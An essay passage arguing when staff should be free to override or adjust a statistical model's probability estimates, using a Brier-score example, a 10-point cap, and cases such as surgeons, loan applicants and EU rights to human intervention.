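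Suppose a model gives 30% in a large group of cases. In most of them, staff know nothing extra but still move the figure by 15 points in random directions when they can edit freely. In a few, they know a fact that makes the true probability 90%, and they enter 90%. If edits were capped at 10 points, staff would move the figure by only 5 points when they knew nothing extra, but could raise it only to 40% when they knew the decisive fact. By the Brier score, free editing is better than leaving the model alone if staff know such a fact in more than about 6% of cases, and better than the cap if they know one in more than about 7%. The child-abuse screeners may well have known such facts in more than 7% of cases when a fault corrupted the scores, whereas students who adjusted forecasts of computer-generated share prices had no such facts to go on.

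This argument is stronger when conditions have just changed, because caps, combining formulas and prediction sets rely on past cases and are least reliable then. A 10-point cap in early 2009 would have blocked some of the economists' most valuable corrections. An organisation could lift its limits when someone documents a specific event, but it would have to trust staff to recognise one.

People also need to be able to override a model for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A surgeon who is responsible for an operation needs to be able to reject a risk estimate that seems wrong, or the responsibility is only nominal. Someone refused a loan needs to reach a person who can change the result. EU data protection law already gives people the right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions and the right to contest the outcome.

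These two reasons support letting people make the decision more than they support letting people change the model's number. Software can keep the model's 30% in the file, put the surgeon's 60% beside it and leave the choice of treatment to the surgeon. The surgeon then has full authority, the patient has someone to appeal to, and a reviewer can later score both figures. This works less well when another program needs a single input. Purchasing software cannot order stock from two ranges, so somebody has to decide which one it uses.
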